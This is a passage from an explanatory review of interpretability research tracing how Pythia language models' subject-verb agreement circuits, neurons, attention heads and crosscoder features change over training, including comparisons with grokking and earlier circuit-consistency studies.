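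| pythia-1b | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| pythia-410m, median | 473 | 154 | 51 | 20 | 16 | 22 |
| pythia-410m, seed 1 | 462 | 170 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| pythia-410m, seed 9 | 472 | 154 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| pythia-410m, seed 4 | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

In every run, the final circuit needs fewer neurons than the one at step 2000, usually far fewer. Most of the drop happens by step 18,000, and in several runs the number then gradually rises again.

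Seeds 3 and 4 are special cases because their training loss spiked, at around steps 83,000 and 123,000, and their neuron counts jumped at the same time. In seed 3, agreement behaviour survived and the count came down again. Seed 4 lost much of its ability to handle agreement and relearned it, but training ended before the new circuit could shrink.

Most of the remaining neurons were in the set earlier in training. In pythia-1b, all 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were already among the 42 at step 8000, and 18 of them were still in the final set. Agreement seems to become concentrated in a few of the original neurons rather than moving to new ones. The runs with loss spikes again differed. Between steps 50,000 and 143,000, seed 3 kept none of its 12 neurons and seed 4 kept one of its 35, so a model can evidently rebuild agreement with almost entirely different neurons.

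The count depends on how well the gradient method ranks neurons as well as on the size of the mechanism, so it can fall without the mechanism shrinking. If the method ranked neurons poorly at step 2000, reaching 50% would take more of them even if a small group had a large effect. Yao and colleagues also tested a version of the scoring that includes a neuron's effect through later MLPs. Under both versions, the top 16 neurons provided less than a fifth of the full set's effect at step 2000 and more than half at the end of training. This is reassuring, but both versions rely on gradients, so both could have ranked neurons poorly at step 2000.

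### The attention heads change too

In pythia-1b, two attention heads in the final layer at first did most of the carrying of the subject's grammatical number to the last word, and a head two layers earlier later took over. Each head's score is the smaller of its necessity and sufficiency, in percent. Layers are numbered from 0 to 15.

| Head | Step 1000 | 2000 | 5000 | 8000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
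|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 2 | 48 | 31 | 24 | 18 | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Layer 15, head 7 | 43 | 49 | 51 | 43 | 25 | 9 | 4 |
| Layer 13, head 7 | under 2 | under 4 | 12 | 22 | 41 | 55 | 67 |

The new head grows at every checkpoint for most of training, with no sign of a jump. Arora and colleagues followed two other tasks in the same model, pythia-1b, so this result shows that at least some of its grammatical mechanisms don't change in discrete stages.

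The heads that the important neurons acted through also changed during training. To find which head a neuron relied on, Yao and colleagues swapped the neuron's activity, then repeated the swap while holding one head at its original value. Any part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Early in training, most of the important neurons acted through head 7 in layer 15. Later their routes were mixed, and by the end most acted through the head in layer 13.

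Hardly anything comes after an attention head in the last layer, so its output has to favour the right verb more or less directly. A head in layer 13 leaves two more layers in which neurons can act on the number signal, and the final circuit uses them.

The new head also reads from a new place. The heads in layer 15 took the number almost entirely from the subject. The head in layer 13 did so too at first, but it came to rely on the preposition as well. When Yao and colleagues swapped only what this head reads from the preposition, the effect was negligible at step 8000, at 0.009, and reached 0.184 by the end. The corresponding figure for the subject was 0.380. (They describe these numbers as fractions of the head's own effect, but they match the heads' sufficiency scores too closely for that, so they are probably plain sufficiencies.)

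So for agreement, too, the model first learns to carry information directly from the subject and later adds an intermediate step. This result, from a different grammatical variable and a different method, supports the order that Arora and colleagues found.

The ten smaller models don't all develop in the same way. Their three most important heads changed in every run, but the leading head stayed the same in four. In the other six, the new leading head was in an earlier layer in three runs, a later layer in two, and the same layer in one. The leading head scored lower at the end of training than at step 2000 in eight of the ten runs. In most of these models, then, fewer neurons come to handle number at the subject, but number does not come to be carried by a single head.

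### The final agreement circuit in pythia-1b

Yao and colleagues then tried to describe the finished pythia-1b with as few parts as possible. Their circuit contains 18 neurons and the head in layer 13:

- Ten neurons at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, respond to plural nouns.
- The head carries the signal to the last word.
- Eight neurons there, in layers 14 and 15, affect the choice of verb.

The plural detectors also respond to plural nouns outside the template's vocabulary. Across 447 pairs of nouns, their average activity was between 1.0 and 3.6 for plurals and close to zero for singulars. It was also close to zero for words that aren't nouns, so these neurons don't distinguish singular nouns from other words. That would fit a model that starts out favoring singular verbs and learns when to override that default. But this can't fully explain agreement, because some of the neurons at the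 last word respond specifically to singular subjects.

Of the eight neurons at the last word, three push the model towards the right verb and five push it away. Removing those five widens the agreement gap by 25%. Yao and colleagues kept them because they wanted to describe what the model does rather than find the best-scoring circuit.

The circuit as a whole is 78% necessary and 83% sufficient. The average gap in the intact model is 3.48, so the right verb is about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. Replacing the circuit's activity with its average lowers the gap to 0.76, which leaves the right verb about twice as likely. Swapping in the circuit's activity from the source moves the gap to −2.29, which makes the source's verb about ten times as likely as the base's. Applying both interventions to every neuron in the relevant layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, raises the scores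 only to 83% and 88%.

Within the head, a single direction does nearly all the work:

| Part of the head's output | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 dimensions | 67% | 68% |
| One direction, learned with DAS | 71% | 71% |
| The other 255 dimensions | −5% | −3% |

The direction does slightly better than the whole head, and the rest of the head has a slight opposite effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz predict this pattern when DAS maximises an effect, but here it is too small to matter.

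The circuit also works on sentences other than those used to find it:

| Test | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (original) | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | 76% | 80% |
| No words between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia sentences | 73% | 82% |
| New subject nouns | not reported | 82% |
| New verbs | not reported | 85% |
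| Adverb before the verb | not reported | 42% |

The circuit works equally well with nouns and verbs outside the template's vocabulary. But after an adverb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", the model still prefers the original verb after the swap. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the last word may work only when that word ends a noun phrase. If so, the model must use other neurons after "often", and nobody has identified them.

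Yao and colleagues relied partly on judgement to choose the circuit's neurons. They started with the neurons that scored highest on the gradient method and added a few by hand because their output pointed along a number direction found with DAS. They then removed the three that mattered least of these 21 candidates, but the remaining 18 all rank in the top 35 under three different scoring methods.

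They also chose which parts of the model to consider, leaving out the weaker head in layer 15 and the neurons at the preposition, although both carry some information about number. They left out the first MLP at the subject as well, because removing it damages the model's predictions in general. They think this MLP may be what first constructs the number feature. The circuit is a good account of one route from subject to verb in one training run, but it doesn't explain where the number signal comes from, and a different seed of the same model would probably need a different list of parts.

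### From particular words to grammatical classes

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) studies whether neurons come to represent something different during training, which counting them doesn't show. It uses crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on several checkpoints at once. Each feature has one activity value shared by all the checkpoints, but the crosscoder learns separately how the feature appears in each checkpoint's states. This makes it possible to follow a feature across checkpoints, whereas the features of ordinary autoencoders have no natural counterparts from one checkpoint to the next.

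One method estimates how much removing each feature would weaken the model's preference for the right verb at each checkpoint. It then divides the size of each effect by the feature's total across checkpoints. If a feature's effects at three checkpoints are 0.4, 0.1 and 0, its shares are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so it is considered important mainly at the first checkpoint.

They used the middle layer of pythia-1b after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (about steps 500, 2000 and 143,000). These are some of the features they found:

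| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features that matter early often respond to particular words or parts of words, while later ones tend to respond to grammatical classes. New features kept appearing after accuracy levelled off. Bayazit and colleagues saw a similar development in OLMo-1B over a much longer training run.

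Early in training, many features in BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, were specific to one language. By the end of training, the languages shared more of the features important for number agreement, especially English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and much of Hindi's overlap with the other languages came from punctuation features.

Most of the later neurons were already part of the larger early sets. This complicates one way of combining these results with the neuron counts, in which hundreds of early neurons each handle a few words and a handful of general plural detectors later replace them. Either general detectors were there from the start and the other neurons dropped out, or the surviving neurons came to respond to more words. Measuring the ten final plural detectors on the 447 noun pairs at step 2000 would distinguish these possibilities.

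The late preposition feature also fits the growing role of the preposition in the route Yao and colleagues describe. This could be a coincidence, because the two studies use different sentences and the crosscoder covers only one layer.

All the crosscoder results call for some caution because the feature descriptions are the researchers' interpretations of the text that activates the features, and the effects are gradient estimates. A share also doesn't show how large an effect is, so a feature with a share of 0.99 at the last checkpoint could still matter very little. Because the shares use absolute values, a feature that first hurts agreement and later helps it would look like one that matters throughout.

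### When information changes from harmful to helpful

Dahiya and Blondin found such a reversal by following the Mary and John task through the training of Pythia models. In that task, the right name is the one that isn't repeated.

Early in training, the models did worse than chance. At step 2000, the 160-million-parameter model gave the right name the higher probability in 32% of prompts, even though its general next-word prediction kept improving. The same dip appeared in nine other training runs of a model that size.

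Dahiya and Blondin replaced the model's state at the second "John" with the state from a prompt that had a new name there. At step 2000, this raised the right name's advantage by 0.95 logits. At the end of training, the same intervention lowered it by 4.12 logits. The information at that position had hurt the model's predictions earlier in training, but the model came to depend on it.

They trace the dip to two processes that develop at different times. A group of heads learns early to copy the repeated name, and another head later learns to suppress it. The suppressing head's attention to the name's second mention rose from under 1% at step 2000 to 85% at step 3000. Giving the early model this head's final weights closed 35% of the gap between the early and final preferences, and 68% in the 410-million-parameter model. Multiplying the suppressing head's early output by 16 left accuracy below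 chance, so the early version wasn't just a weaker form of the final one.

In studies of grammar, a newly trained DAS direction could hide such a reversal, because DAS may find a direction that works even where swapping the whole state would push the prediction the other way. Plotting vanilla interchange beside DAS at each checkpoint would reveal the difference.

### Can the algorithm stay the same while the circuit changes?

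An earlier study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), seems to have found more stability. According to Yao and colleagues, it followed Pythia's circuits for four tasks, including subject–verb agreement, and found that the algorithm stayed the same through training, although the circuit's components and size could change.

This is consistent with the findings on agreement if "algorithm" means a fairly general procedure: store the subject's number, carry it to the last word, and favour the matching verb. Pythia-1b could do all three at step 2000 with 555 neurons and two heads in the last layer, and it still does all three at the end of training with different heads and far fewer neurons. Tigges and colleagues also analysed whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so their study couldn't have detected a change in the number of neurons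 within a block.

The algorithm does change when described in more detail. Carrying number information directly from the subject is a different procedure from carrying part of it through the preposition, and an interchange intervention at the preposition distinguishes the two. Recognising "-ans" and a list of other endings also differs from recognising plural nouns as a class, even if both give the right verb on every test sentence. Both descriptions of training are therefore correct, at different levels of detail.

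Yao and colleagues compare the change to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and later replaces memorisation with a sparser, more general solution. They hypothesise that the early circuit emerges partly by chance from whatever features are useful, then serves as a scaffold for a more specialised one. The comparison fits the internal changes but not the behaviour. In grokking, performance on new examples improves long after the network has mastered its training examples, whereas here accuracy on the test sentences was already at its best around step 2000.

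Researchers could test directly whether the early mechanism is less general. They could learn a number direction at step 2000 from the 16 subject nouns in the template, try it on new nouns, and repeat this at later checkpoints. If the early model relies on particular words, the direction should work much worse on new nouns at step 2000 than at the end of training, even though the model chooses the right verb for them at both points. If the direction works equally well throughout, training mostly changes which parts of the model carry number, and the variable is there from the time the model learns agreement.
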